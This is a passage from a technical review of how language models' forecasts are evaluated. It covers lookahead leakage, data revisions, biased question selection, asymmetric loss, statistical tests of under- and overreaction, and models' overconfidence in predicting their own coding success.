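| May 2023 to April 2024 | Simulated, after training cutoff | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 to June 2025 | Real time | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

GPT-4 Turbo looked fairly competitive only for months that its training data covered. One set of its inflation forecasts is especially suspicious. When the researchers set the date to May 2021 and asked about inflation a year later, 17.5% of the answers were 8.6%, close to the eventual figure of 8.53%, even though inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years.

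GPT-4 Turbo's real-time forecasts for the coming year barely changed from month to month. The model had no internet access and its prompt contained no recent figures, so it had no news to react to, and the lack of change is not evidence of underreaction. When the researchers added search results, the forecasts moved more but did not reliably become more accurate. The model is old by now, so the study is more useful as a warning about simulated forecasts than as a measure of what current models can do.

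Leakage also changes the verdict on rationality. A model that remembers every outcome makes no errors and passes every test. A partial memory can have the opposite effect. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, describe a contaminated forecast in a form equivalent to

f = q + λ(Y − q)

Here q is the rational forecast and λ is the share of the remaining surprise that has leaked. The error is (1 − λ)(Y − q), so it has the same sign as the leaked part of the forecast.

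Suppose only the later of two forecasts contains a leak, perhaps because a search tool returned a page that someone had since updated. If the legitimate news and the remaining uncertainty have equal variances, the error-on-revision slope is

λ(1 − λ) / (1 + λ²)

With λ = 0.5 the slope is 0.20, which looks like underreaction even though the model responded fully to the news. If the same share leaks into both forecasts, this slope is zero but the martingale slope is positive, because the leak has already moved the first forecast part of the way to the outcome and later news tends to move the forecast further in the same direction. With λ = 0.5 and first beliefs that vary as much as the news, the martingale slope is 0.17, which a researcher could mistake for entrenchment.

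### Testing for leaks

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checks whether models follow an instruction to ignore information from after a set date. The prompts give the US interest rate, economic growth and inflation, and ask for a forecast of one of these a year ahead. One prompt might say that today is 15 May 2005 and forbid using any knowledge from after May 2002, apart from the figures supplied. A second prompt has the same figures and prohibition but says that today is 15 February 2030. A model that follows the instruction should give the same spread of answers to both.

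Eliseev and Seleznev ran this test on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 with figures from 80 dates, collecting 100 answers to each prompt. All three models failed for all three variables, even after a Bonferroni correction for the 80 dates. With the figures for November 2008, the models forecast lower values under the real date because they usually interpreted the figures as the start of a recession. Under the fake date, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation.

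The models also failed a version of the test that allowed information up to the real date. This result is harder to interpret, because a forecaster in November 2008 would have known about the banking crisis. A model that uses this information isn't necessarily drawing on later events, but its accuracy may still be misleading, because it will lack such background when it forecasts next year. Other answers contained clear leaks. For example, when Qwen3 forecast inflation as of August 2008, it referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

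A model might also fail the test simply because the year 2030 affects its answers. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by trying different dates after the models' release. The answers changed somewhat from one later date to another, but usually much less than they did between the real and fake dates. Passing the test would not prove that a model is free of leaked information either, because the same leak could influence both answers.

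Gao and colleagues measure memory more directly. They give Meta's Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date, with no news, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day, with "don't know" as a third option. The recall score is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after it announced a government loan and its shares soared, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

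They then had the model rate 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for a company's share price, and ran the regression

Y = β₁f + β₂L + β₃(L × f) + u

where Y is the next day's return, f the rating and L the recall score. A positive β₃ means that the ratings predict returns better where the model remembers more. A rating one step higher predicted a return 0.21 percentage points higher, and each standard deviation of recall added 0.067 points to that effect, about a third of it.

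This is reasonable evidence of leakage, though the model remembers heavily reported days best, and headlines might predict returns better on those days even without leakage. In 2024, after the training cutoff, every recall score was below 0.0001, which left almost no variation from which to estimate an interaction. The lack of a significant interaction that year, which Gao and colleagues regard as confirmation, is therefore weak evidence. The fall in the scores, from an average of about 0.88 in 2020, is better evidence that they measure memory.

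A stated training cutoff doesn't fully protect a study from leaked answers. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, gave the date of a November 2023 summit when they told it that its cutoff was November. The model may have guessed the date, because reports of a possible meeting had appeared in October. The researchers consider a model's release date a safer limit.

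Search tools can also leak answers. A search for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Search engines also use newer knowledge to rank old pages. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned pages on US politics, an association that became strong only after 6 January 2021.

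### Statistics revised after the forecast

Published statistics about past periods can leak information that became available only later. Agencies correct their figures as late reports arrive, so a database downloaded today differs from what forecasters saw at the time.

*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) describes a comparison between an AI system from Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's combined forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024/25 season. Google's system made its forecasts afterwards from corrected data, while the official forecasters had used the figures available each week. A *Nature* paper by Aygün and colleagues had reported that Google's system did better, with a lower average penalty (25.9 against 29.1, an improvement of 11%).

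Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest available figure later changed. A ratio below 1 in the table means Google's system did better.

| Later revision to the latest figure | Google's penalty relative to the official forecast |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |
| All forecasts | 0.89 |

The advantage disappeared where the data hardly changed. Nine of the 1,430 forecasts accounted for 20% of the total difference, and in those cases an early figure that later proved badly wrong had skewed the official forecast. Leakage would produce this pattern, though a better system might also gain most in unusual weeks. A revised version of Google's system later forecast in real time during the 2025/26 season and ranked first for all three diseases in the comparison, so the fault lay in the original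 test and not necessarily in the method.

Revised data can also make a rational forecaster fail a test for predictable errors. Suppose a hospital reports 100 admissions last week, and the corrected figure is equally likely to be 70 or 130. Next week's admissions will equal the corrected figure. The best forecast is 100, and its error will be −30 or +30. If a researcher regresses the errors on the corrected figures for last week, the slope is 1. The forecaster then seems to have ignored the most important number, although it never saw the corrected figure.

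Telling a model which version of the data to use may not help. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past US growth rates as first published and as later revised. Its answers mixed the two versions, regardless of which one they requested. On a typical date, there was also a good chance that its answers would wrongly treat some major statistics as already released.

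### Questions chosen after their answers

A researcher who tests a model on old questions can score only those with known answers. This favours events that happened, because a question such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve yes at any time but can't resolve no until 2036.

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 40% to each of 1,000 events that might happen within ten years, and those that do happen are spread evenly over the decade. After one year, 40 of the events have happened and none of the other questions has resolved. The researcher adds 100 one-year questions, also with a correct forecast of 40%, of which 40 resolve yes and 60 no. The average error over the 140 resolved questions is

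(80 × 0.6 − 60 × 0.4) / 140 = +0.17

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but looks far too cautious about predicting change.

The Sudan question comes from a dataset that Halawi and colleagues built from questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset, and at least 10% in another, resolved early in this way. If 10% of 1,000 independent questions had this fault and the forecaster gave each a 40% chance, the average error would be +0.06, nearly four standard errors from zero. A model could instead use information about how researchers build such datasets to deduce the answers, and so appear to forecast very well. Researchers can avoid both problems by keeping only questions whose answer would be known by the evaluation date, whatever it turned out to be.

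Questions written from old news articles can also reveal their answers. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions in that dataset.

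People's forecasts can leak to a model, just as outcomes can. Questions on prediction platforms often stay open for months or years, and the crowd's probability may appear in the model's training data or search results. If the model copies it, a finding that the model matches people is circular. Tests for predictable errors have the same problem. A model that copies the crowd's forecasts on two dates also copies the revision between them, so a test of underreaction measures the crowd's underreaction rather than the model's. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the model the crowd forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it.

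### Forecasters with unequal costs

The tests so far do not suit a forecaster with unequal costs, such as the contractor who quotes extra time to avoid overruns. Suppose each day of underestimate costs the contractor $3 and each day of overestimate costs $1. Raising the forecast slightly saves money at the $3 rate if the job turns out longer than the forecast, and loses money at the $1 rate if it turns out shorter. It is worth raising as long as

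3 × P(Y > f) > 1 × P(Y < f)

The two sides are equal when P(Y < f) = 3/4, so the best report is the 75th percentile. If the durations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 days, this percentile is 2.7 days above the average, and the average error is −2.7 days. Similar penalties could justify a model's overestimates of its own running time.

The bias also affects other tests. On jobs with a standard deviation of 8 days, the contractor adds 5.4 days instead of 2.7, so anything that signals an uncertain job will predict a more negative error, even though the contractor has used all the information properly. The standard test can also miss a real bias. If the contractor's costs justify adding 2.7 days but its estimates run 2.7 days too low, the average error is zero and the test detects no problem.

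Suppose the penalty for a probability forecast is its squared error, tripled when the forecast is too low. The forecaster then minimizes the expected penalty by reporting triple the odds it believes, so 20% becomes 43% and 50% becomes 75%.

Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, developed a way to test rationality without knowing the costs. In its squared-error form, underestimates have a weight of α and overestimates a weight of 1 − α, so α = 0.5 means equal costs and α = 0.75 means that underestimates cost three times as much. Let D be 1 when the forecast is too high and 0 otherwise. A rational forecaster satisfies

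E[Z(α − D)|e|] = 0

for every Z in its information set. Setting Z = 1 gives an estimate of α:

α = total size of overestimates / total size of all errors

Some value of α will always fit this single condition, so a bias alone can't show irrationality. The test needs at least one more piece of information, such as the type of house. Suppose the contractor's overestimates add up to 75 days and its underestimates to 25 on wooden houses, while the totals on brick houses are 25 and 75. Wooden houses then imply α = 0.75 and brick houses imply α = 0.25. No single α can explain both, so the test rejects rationality, assuming the relative costs of over- and underestimating are the same for both types of house. The test statistic measures how badly the best single α violates all the conditions together, and follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of conditions.

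The same economists applied the test to 108 professional forecasters of US output growth in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005). Ninety of them underestimated growth on average. The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression rejected rationality for 29 at the 5% level, compared with about five expected by chance. Two versions of Elliott and colleagues' test, which allows for unequal costs, rejected it for seven and five forecasters. Most estimates of α lay between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, overestimates cost 1.5 times as much as underestimates, which is plausible for someone whose clients would lose money in an unexpected slump.

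This does not prove that the forecasters were rational. Some had given only 20 forecasts, and Elliott and colleagues warn that the test is weak in such small samples. The test also assumes a particular shape for the costs. Patton and Timmermann show that other tests can work when the cost function is unknown, but only under assumptions about how the data arise.

### What a model's costs could be

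A language model loses no money when its forecast is wrong, so an estimate of α describes a pattern in its errors and doesn't reveal a motive. The pattern might still come from training, for example if raters penalized confident wrong answers more than vague ones.

Training on a scoring rule is less likely to justify a bias. A scoring rule is proper if the honest forecast has the best expected score. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that many proper rules still penalise misses in one direction more than the other. When the right probability is 10%, answering 5% loses about 1.9 times as much expected score as answering 15% under the logarithmic score. Under the Brier score, the two losses are equal. The honest forecast is still the best choice while later questions resemble the training questions,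 but Buchweitz and colleagues show that hedging can help when conditions change.

Sometimes the prompt doesn't make clear whether the model should estimate the average, the median or the most common result. Suppose nine jobs in ten take 1 hour and the tenth takes 11. The average is 2 hours, while the median and the most common result are both 1 hour. A model asked for its "best estimate" could reasonably answer 1 hour, and its errors would average +1 hour.

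Researchers can't resolve this uncertainty for the professionals in an old survey, but with a language model they can state the costs in the prompt or ask directly for the 75th percentile. The test then checks whether 75% of outcomes fall below the reported values, and whether that share is the same for every kind of job the model could distinguish.

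## Why studies disagree about the direction

Studies could disagree about whether models react too little or too much even if everyone agreed on what a model should report. Researchers use different tests and give models stronger or weaker evidence. The models also differ in how much information they already have and how long they have been working. Any of these differences could reverse the direction a study finds.

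### Two tests with opposite labels

The martingale slope depends on the level of a belief, while the error-on-revision slope depends on the size of the latest revision. The same forecaster can therefore look entrenched by one measure and overreactive by the other.

Suppose questions open at a well-founded 60% or 40%, and news then moves the right probability up or down by 15 points, equally often. The forecaster responds correctly to news against its opening view, but moves twice as far as it should after news that supports it. From 60% it goes to 90% or 45%, and from 40% it goes to 10% or 55%. Its average belief moves from 60% to 67.5%, or from 40% to 32.5%, so the martingale slope is

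(0.075 + 0.075) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.75

which He and colleagues would call entrenchment. But each 30-point revision goes 15 points too far, while the 15-point revisions are right, so the error-on-revision slope is

−(0.30 × 0.15) / (0.30² + 0.15²) = −0.40

which is overreaction. Both labels are fair, because this forecaster becomes entrenched by overreacting to news that supports its view.

The labels can also be reversed. A forecaster might start at 90% when 70% is right, or at 10% when 30% is right, and then revise to 80% or 20%. Its martingale slope of −0.25 looks like overreaction, but its error-on-revision slope of +1 looks like underreaction, because it made only half the correction it needed.

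He and colleagues found entrenchment, while *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* found overreaction, but they used different tests, so the results do not directly conflict. The choice of test can't explain every disagreement, because Akke and colleagues used the martingale slope, as He and colleagues did, and found overreaction. A more likely reason for that difference is that the models Akke and colleagues tested received new data, while those He and colleagues tested did not.

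### Weak and strong news

People react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people signals of 16 strengths. Each person started with a belief of 50% and received a signal that was right with a known probability p, so the correct new belief was p. People changed their beliefs too much when p was below 60% and too little when it was above about 67%. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were.

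Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people perceive the strength of a signal imprecisely and so pull their estimate of it toward a middling value. If S is the log odds of p, the strength that people perceive is, on average,

0.88 × S^0.76

The table shows what a forecaster who followed this formula exactly would report, starting from 50%.

| Accuracy of the signal | Belief after the signal | Error-on-revision slope |
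|---|---|---|
| 52% | 53.2% | −0.38 |
| 55% | 56.5% | −0.23 |
| 64% | 64% | 0 |
| 80% | 75.5% | +0.17 |
| 95% | 88.1% | +0.18 |

Two careful studies of this forecaster could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one used weak news and the other used strong news. A study that mixed the two would be weighted toward strong news, because large revisions influence the regression much more than small ones. If half the signals were 52% accurate and half 95% accurate, the pooled slope would be +0.18.

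The choice of signals seems to have shaped the research on people. Psychologists had concluded that people mostly underreact, but they had hardly tested the weak signals that produce overreaction. Augenblick and colleagues cite a survey of more than 500 experimental treatments in 21 papers, none of which used a signal less than 60% accurate.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, report a similar pattern in language models. They repeated an earlier experiment in which people forecast a series affected by temporary and permanent shocks. The best rule is to move the forecast by a fixed share of its latest error. That share is 0 in a stable series, where every shock is temporary, and 0.94 in a very unstable one, where most of each shock lasts. The models moved by 0.15 to 0.40 of the error in the stable series and by 0.26 to 0.71 in the unstable one, so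 they overreacted to uninformative errors and underreacted to informative ones.

These results may have a simpler explanation, since a model that moved its forecast by 0.4 of its latest error in every series would also overreact in the first case and underreact in the second. The models did respond more in the unstable series, but perhaps not by much. They were also older models, such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, with any optional reasoning modes switched off.

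Other experiments support only part of the pattern. The smaller models in *Behavioral Economics of AI* and Qwen3-32B showed the largest bias when the latest value was least useful for predicting the next one. But Qwen3-32B's slope was still clearly negative when shocks never faded. If signal strength alone explained the bias, Qwen3-32B should have overreacted little in that case, although noise could explain the negative slope.

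*Huge If True* (2026) models people who see a single number and must infer from it both how large the news is and how much it matters. A very large surprise can make them doubt that the news matters much, so their response levels off as the surprise grows. An experiment on signal strength should therefore vary how reliable the news is without also varying how dramatic it sounds.

Poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the main problem for newer models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on invented classes of protein and specified how likely each class was to produce each experimental result. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but modern reasoning models calculated the right probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. With a news article, a model has to judge for itself how informative the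 evidence is. If it misjudges this, it will change its forecast too much or too little even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

### Averages of people and averages of answers

Economists have a similar dispute. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found underreaction in average forecasts, while Bordalo and co-authors (2020) found overreaction in individual ones, and these findings can both be true of the same people.

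Suppose inflation is about to differ from its usual level by an unknown amount. Each of many economists sees that amount plus an independent error of the same typical size. On average, half of what each one sees is error, so each forecasts half of it. If the true amount is 2 points, the economists see 2 points on average and forecast an average of 1. Averaging cancels their individual errors, but the average forecast is still only half the true amount because each economist correctly halved what they saw to allow for error.

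If each economist puts weight w on what they see, the error-on-revision slope is 1/(2w) − 1 for individual forecasts and (1 − w)/w for the average forecast. Unlike the economists' forecasts, many answers from one language model all rest on the same information. Averaging them removes the random variation between answers but leaves any error in that information, so the slope is the same as for a single forecaster whose answers don't vary randomly.

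| Weight on the new information | One forecaster | Average of many people | Average of many answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (rational) | 0 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 (too high) | −0.17 | +0.67 | −0.17 |

In the second row, every economist overreacts, yet their average forecast underreacts. There is no reason to expect this reversal when averaging a hundred answers from one model to the same prompt. *Behavioral Economics of AI* treats each request to a model as a separate participant. This is reasonable for measuring how much answers vary, but a hundred requests with the same graph don't combine different information the way an average of a hundred people's forecasts does.

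Real groups of models can fall in between. Copies that search the news separately may find different articles, so averaging their forecasts can produce some underreaction. But their errors will still be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, averaging any number of forecasters can at most halve the variance of the error. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) shows that behaviour shared across trading agents can leave an error in the market price that adding more agents does not remove.

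Shared behaviour can also make a group overreact. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups adjusted their numbers to reach a common target. A slope of −1 between a group's last miss and its next adjustment would correct the miss exactly. Groups of people undercorrected, with an average slope of −0.77, while groups of language models overcorrected, with an average of −1.39. This shows that combining models does not always make them cautious, although the task was not forecasting and each member had to guess what the others would do.

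The averaging argument also applies to the comparison with people. Yuan and colleagues judged models against the Metaculus community forecast, which combines predictions from people with partly different information. That forecast could move too slowly even if every member were rational, although members can see it and learn from it, which might reduce the effect.

### The weight given to prior knowledge

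Bayes' rule in log odds adds the evidence to the prior, so the prior should have a weight of 1. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gave nine models a candidate answer to a question and measured how much of their original leaning remained. The weight on the prior was between 0.20 and 0.65, so a prior of 90% counted as if it were between 61% and 81%. This makes the models too responsive to what they are shown, unless their original probabilities were overconfident and some discounting would be sensible.

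All nine models also put more weight on the prior when the candidate came in a sentence from the user (0.30 to 0.85) than when it came as the result of a tool call (0.00 to 0.44). A study that puts news in the user's message could therefore find a weaker reaction than one in which the model retrieves the same news with a tool.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) includes an example of a model abandoning its prior. GPT-4o gave an average probability of 0.96 to the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan, then 0.51 after it saw some contrary evidence. An explicit Bayesian calculation gave 0.74. This is about halfway between GPT-4o's two estimates, so the calculation gives the prior and the new evidence roughly equal weight. A different weighting would have made GPT-4o's revision look more or less excessive.

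*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) suggests the opposite. It compares each model's updates with those implied by the model's own estimates of how likely the evidence was. Larger models were more consistent with Bayes' rule, but every model updated less than its own estimates implied. The models may have underreacted to the evidence, or their estimates may have overstated the strength of the evidence while their updates were about right.

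Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, tested whether a model's assigned role changes these weights. They told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to act as the head of a household or the chief executive of a firm. Each started out expecting its income or profit to grow by 3%, then received two pieces of news, one about itself and one about the national economy, each either +5% or −5%. Wang and Liu analysed the 720 answers with what they call a Behavioral Kalman Filter. A Kalman filter is a standard formula for combining a prior with noisy signals, and their version lets the forecaster discount the prior and lets one signal affect the response to the other.

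In both roles, the models gave more weight to personal or company news than to national news. Averaged over the three models, one extra point of personal or company news moved the forecast by about 0.65 points in either role. One extra point of national news moved it by 0.53 points for households and 0.57 for chief executives. Wang and Liu conclude that executives pay more attention to the national economy than households do, but Gemini gave national news more weight in the household role.

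The results for bad news are harder to interpret. Two pieces of good news raised GPT-4o's household forecast by 4 points, while two pieces of bad news lowered it by 8, which Wang and Liu compare to human loss aversion. But if "+5%" means growth of 5%, it is only 2 points above the expected 3%, while −5% is 8 points below, so bad news should have the larger effect even without loss aversion. The same imbalance could explain why Wang and Liu found that the two signals seemed to weaken each other. Giving a model only one signal would have tested this directly, but no trial did so.

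The study also can't establish how much weight the prior received. Every trial started at 3%, so discounting the prior would look the same as a general tendency to give low forecasts. Nobody knows the right weight for either kind of news, so the results show that a role can change a model's response, but not whether that response was too strong.

### Long interactions and approaching deadlines

Models may update properly at first and then respond less to new evidence as an interaction continues. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play repeated games against an opponent with a hidden strategy. They used simple statistical models called linear probes to estimate the models' beliefs about the opponent from the numbers inside the network, then compared the belief updates with those of a Bayesian. For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope relating the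 model's updates to the Bayesian's started near 1, its rational value, and fell below 1 in later rounds. Other games and models showed similar declines.

Smaller updates in later rounds can be correct. Someone who has seen an opponent choose each of two actions ten times should learn very little from one more choice. Sobotka and colleagues compared the updates with Bayesian ones, so their slopes account for this. But the beliefs are estimated with a probe, and if the probe became less accurate in later rounds, that could also make the updates look too small.

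Models overreacted less as these games went on, even though the right updates became smaller. This counts against the idea that models overreact whenever the right update is small. But the right updates became smaller because evidence had accumulated, and each new move was still as informative as before, so the strength of the prior and the strength of the signal may have separate effects.

The order of the evidence can matter too, although a Bayesian would reach the same final belief in any order. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models' estimates of the chance of a conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence.

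News is weaker evidence about an outcome that is further away. An ordinary day's news is little help in predicting the level of the US share market in three months, but a lot of help in predicting its level tomorrow. Augenblick and colleagues used this difference to extend their study to more than 20,000 sporting events and to options on the S&P 500. Beliefs implied by market prices moved too much when the outcome was far away and too little when it was close.

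*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested whether language models' forecasts also change in quality as a deadline approaches. Ten models forecast the outcomes of 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing, without seeing the prices. Each model's score is 1 minus the ratio of its Brier score to the market's, so a positive score means the model beat the market. The table shows three of the models, all with web search.

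| Model | 1% of the way | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.17 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.37 | −0.51 | −0.73 |

All ten models did much worse than the market just before it closed. Underreaction to strong late news would produce this pattern, but the score exaggerates the decline because it divides the gap between the model's and the market's Brier scores by the market's. If the market's Brier score is 0.20 and the model's is 0.22, the model scores −0.10. If both Brier scores fall by 0.16 as the answer becomes clearer, the model scores −0.50, although the gap is still 0.02.

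The models may also have failed to find the late news. Web search improved all ten models' scores just before closing, by 0.73 to 1.71, so they used some of that news. At other times search made forecasts worse. On political questions, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search (−0.005) but scored −0.484 with search, perhaps because it overreacted to the articles it found.

Lee and colleagues measured accuracy rather than updating, and gave no confidence intervals. But they collected five forecasts of every market from every model, so a researcher could use the same data to regress forecast error on forecast revision at each stage. A slope that rose from negative to positive as the deadline approached would match the pattern in human markets.

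### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would use one model and one set of questions, and vary signal strength and prior knowledge independently. The questions could be about events resolved after the model's release, such as whether a named company's profits rose. The researcher first asks the model for a probability without giving it any news. A second version of each question replaces the company's name with a code and gives the model's first probability as the base rate. The model then starts from the same belief in both versions, but it can use what it knows about the company only in the first.

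*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) had already used the idea of holding a belief fixed while changing what supports it. Six heads in ten flips and sixty in a hundred both suggest a 60% chance of heads, but ten more heads should raise the first estimate to 80% and the second to only 64%. For a yes-or-no question with an independent report of known accuracy, however, the right update depends only on the starting probability and the report, so any difference between the named and coded versions would come from prior knowledge.

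The researcher then adds a report from a source that is right 52%, 60%, 80% or 95% of the time. From an opening belief of 70%, a report of yes should raise the forecast to 72%, 78%, 90% or 98%, respectively. If L is the log odds of a forecast and S is the log odds of the report's accuracy, with a minus sign when the report says no, the regression is

L₂ = c + βL₁ + αS + u, with the null hypothesis c = 0 and α = β = 1

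*On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) applied this kind of regression to people, varying their confidence in the prior and the accuracy of the signal. Greater confidence raised β by about 0.1, and α was larger for weaker signals. The rival explanations predict different results for a language model.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Signal strength | α above 1 for 52% reports and below 1 for 95% reports, in both versions |
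| Prior knowledge | Smaller updates in the named version at every level of accuracy |
| Choice of test | Martingale and error-on-revision slopes that give opposite labels to the same forecasts |
| Noise | Apparent overreaction that shrinks as the researcher averages more answers |

Noise in the opening forecast would also push β below 1, which could look like the model discounting its prior, so each question needs several answers before and after the report. If single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, ten answers at each stage and 100 questions for each combination would give the average update a standard error of about 0.45 points. That is precise enough to detect a model that updates by 3.2 points when it should update by 2.

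The researcher could then repeat the experiment at the end of a long conversation, or deliver the report through a tool, keeping everything else the same. Recording the forecast after every message would also help, because *BayesBench* (2026) found that tracking how a model's beliefs change can reveal faults that its final accuracy does not.

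## Models' predictions of their own success

A language model that gives itself an 80% chance of fixing a bug is forecasting a yes-or-no event, so researchers can test its estimate like any other forecast. They can also repeat the task dozens of times, which they couldn't do with an election, and use the model's success rate to estimate the right probability.

Researchers usually report overconfidence, which is the predicted success rate minus the actual one. Overconfidence of 20 percentage points is an average error of −0.20, where error is the actual result minus the prediction.

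### Predictions made before starting

Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, then had them attempt the tasks separately. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. The prompt warned that failing a task after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake", which is a reason to give a low estimate, so the unequal consequences of overestimating and underestimating don't justify these errors.

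Most models' estimates still separated easier tasks from harder ones to some extent. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task it solved than to a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 if the estimates are random guesses and 1 if every solved task has a higher estimate than every failed one.

Within the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC. But most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models, and neither of those families showed a trend. A model can also become less overconfident by getting better at programming rather than at self-assessment. If it always estimates its chance of success at 85%, its overconfidence falls as it solves more tasks.

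### Learning from a record of failures

Barkan and colleagues next offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and chose whether to accept. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The conversation included earlier offers and programs, but showed results only for contracts the model had accepted.

The researchers made half the contracts solvable, using 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable contracts once. They replaced some tasks for GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the solvable contracts would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

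GPT 4.1 hardly changed its average estimate or the share of contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its average estimate somewhat and was accepting only about half the time by the fifth contract, so its profit rose. GPT 4.5 and the other Sonnet models also earned much more by the end, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. AUROC improved only a little for most models, did not improve for Claude Sonnet 3.5, and got worse for several smaller models.

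Even on the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was above 50%. A rational learner would also have stayed above 50%, so the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues stress, which persisted despite repeated failures, is not by itself evidence of underreaction.

Suppose a forecaster starts with an estimate of 80% and gives it the weight of ten past tasks, as if it had seen eight successes and two failures. Statisticians call this a Beta prior. After s successes in n new tasks, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of

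(8 + s) / (10 + n)

After four successes and four failures, the estimate is 12/18, or 67%. The forecaster has used its record correctly, but its estimate is still 17 points too high for these contracts. The right estimate depends heavily on the weight of the prior and the number of results the forecaster has received.

| Weight of the 80% prior, in past tasks | Estimate after 4 successes in 8 | Estimate after 2 successes in 4 |
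|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 60% |
| 10 | 67% | 71% |
| 40 | 75% | 77% |
| 200 | 79% | 79% |

The last column matters because a model that declined half the contracts would have received only about four results, all from the contracts it rated most likely to succeed. If three of the four succeeded, a forecaster with a prior weight of ten should predict 79%, almost the same as at the start.

The choice of tasks also made the models look worse. Of the 464 tasks in the two groups, 58% were solvable, so a model that predicted this rate for every task would still have been 8 points too optimistic. The prompt gave the models some warning by stating that some contracts were "*very* challenging" and that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence.

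GPT 4.1 probably did underreact to its record. Its estimate barely moved after eight mixed results, which implies a prior as strong as evidence from hundreds of tasks. Such a prior would be reasonable if it rested on good evidence about the model's programming ability, but the models had also been too optimistic about the full set of 1,140 tasks. How much GPT 4.1 underreacted depends on its prior, which nobody measured.

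Regressing errors on the model's record would give the wrong answer in this experiment. Each order of contracts appears once, so half the ninth contracts are solvable whatever happened on the first eight. If the forecaster with a prior weight of ten accepts every contract and succeeds eight times, its forecast is 89% and its average error is −0.39. If it fails eight times, its forecast is 44% and its average error is +0.06. Each extra success lowers the average error by 1/18, or 0.056, so the regression would make the forecaster appear to give its record too much weight.

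The same rational learner therefore seems to underreact when judged by its average estimate and to overreact when judged by this regression. It could have avoided both errors only by knowing how the researchers had arranged the contracts. A fairer experiment would vary the share of solvable contracts between sequences, perhaps from 20% to 80%, so that past failures predicted future ones. If outcomes then tended to exceed the model's estimates after good records and fall short of them after bad ones, the model would be giving its record too little weight.

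### Profit without better foresight

Claude Sonnet 3.5 could earn more without improving its AUROC because profit also depends on how high an estimate must be before the model accepts. If a model accepts a fraction h of the solvable contracts and a fraction m of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract, in dollars, is

(h − m) / 2

A model that accepts 98% of solvable contracts and 92% of unsolvable ones earns $0.03. If it became stricter without changing how it ranks contracts, it might accept 65% of solvable contracts and 35% of unsolvable ones, and earn $0.15.

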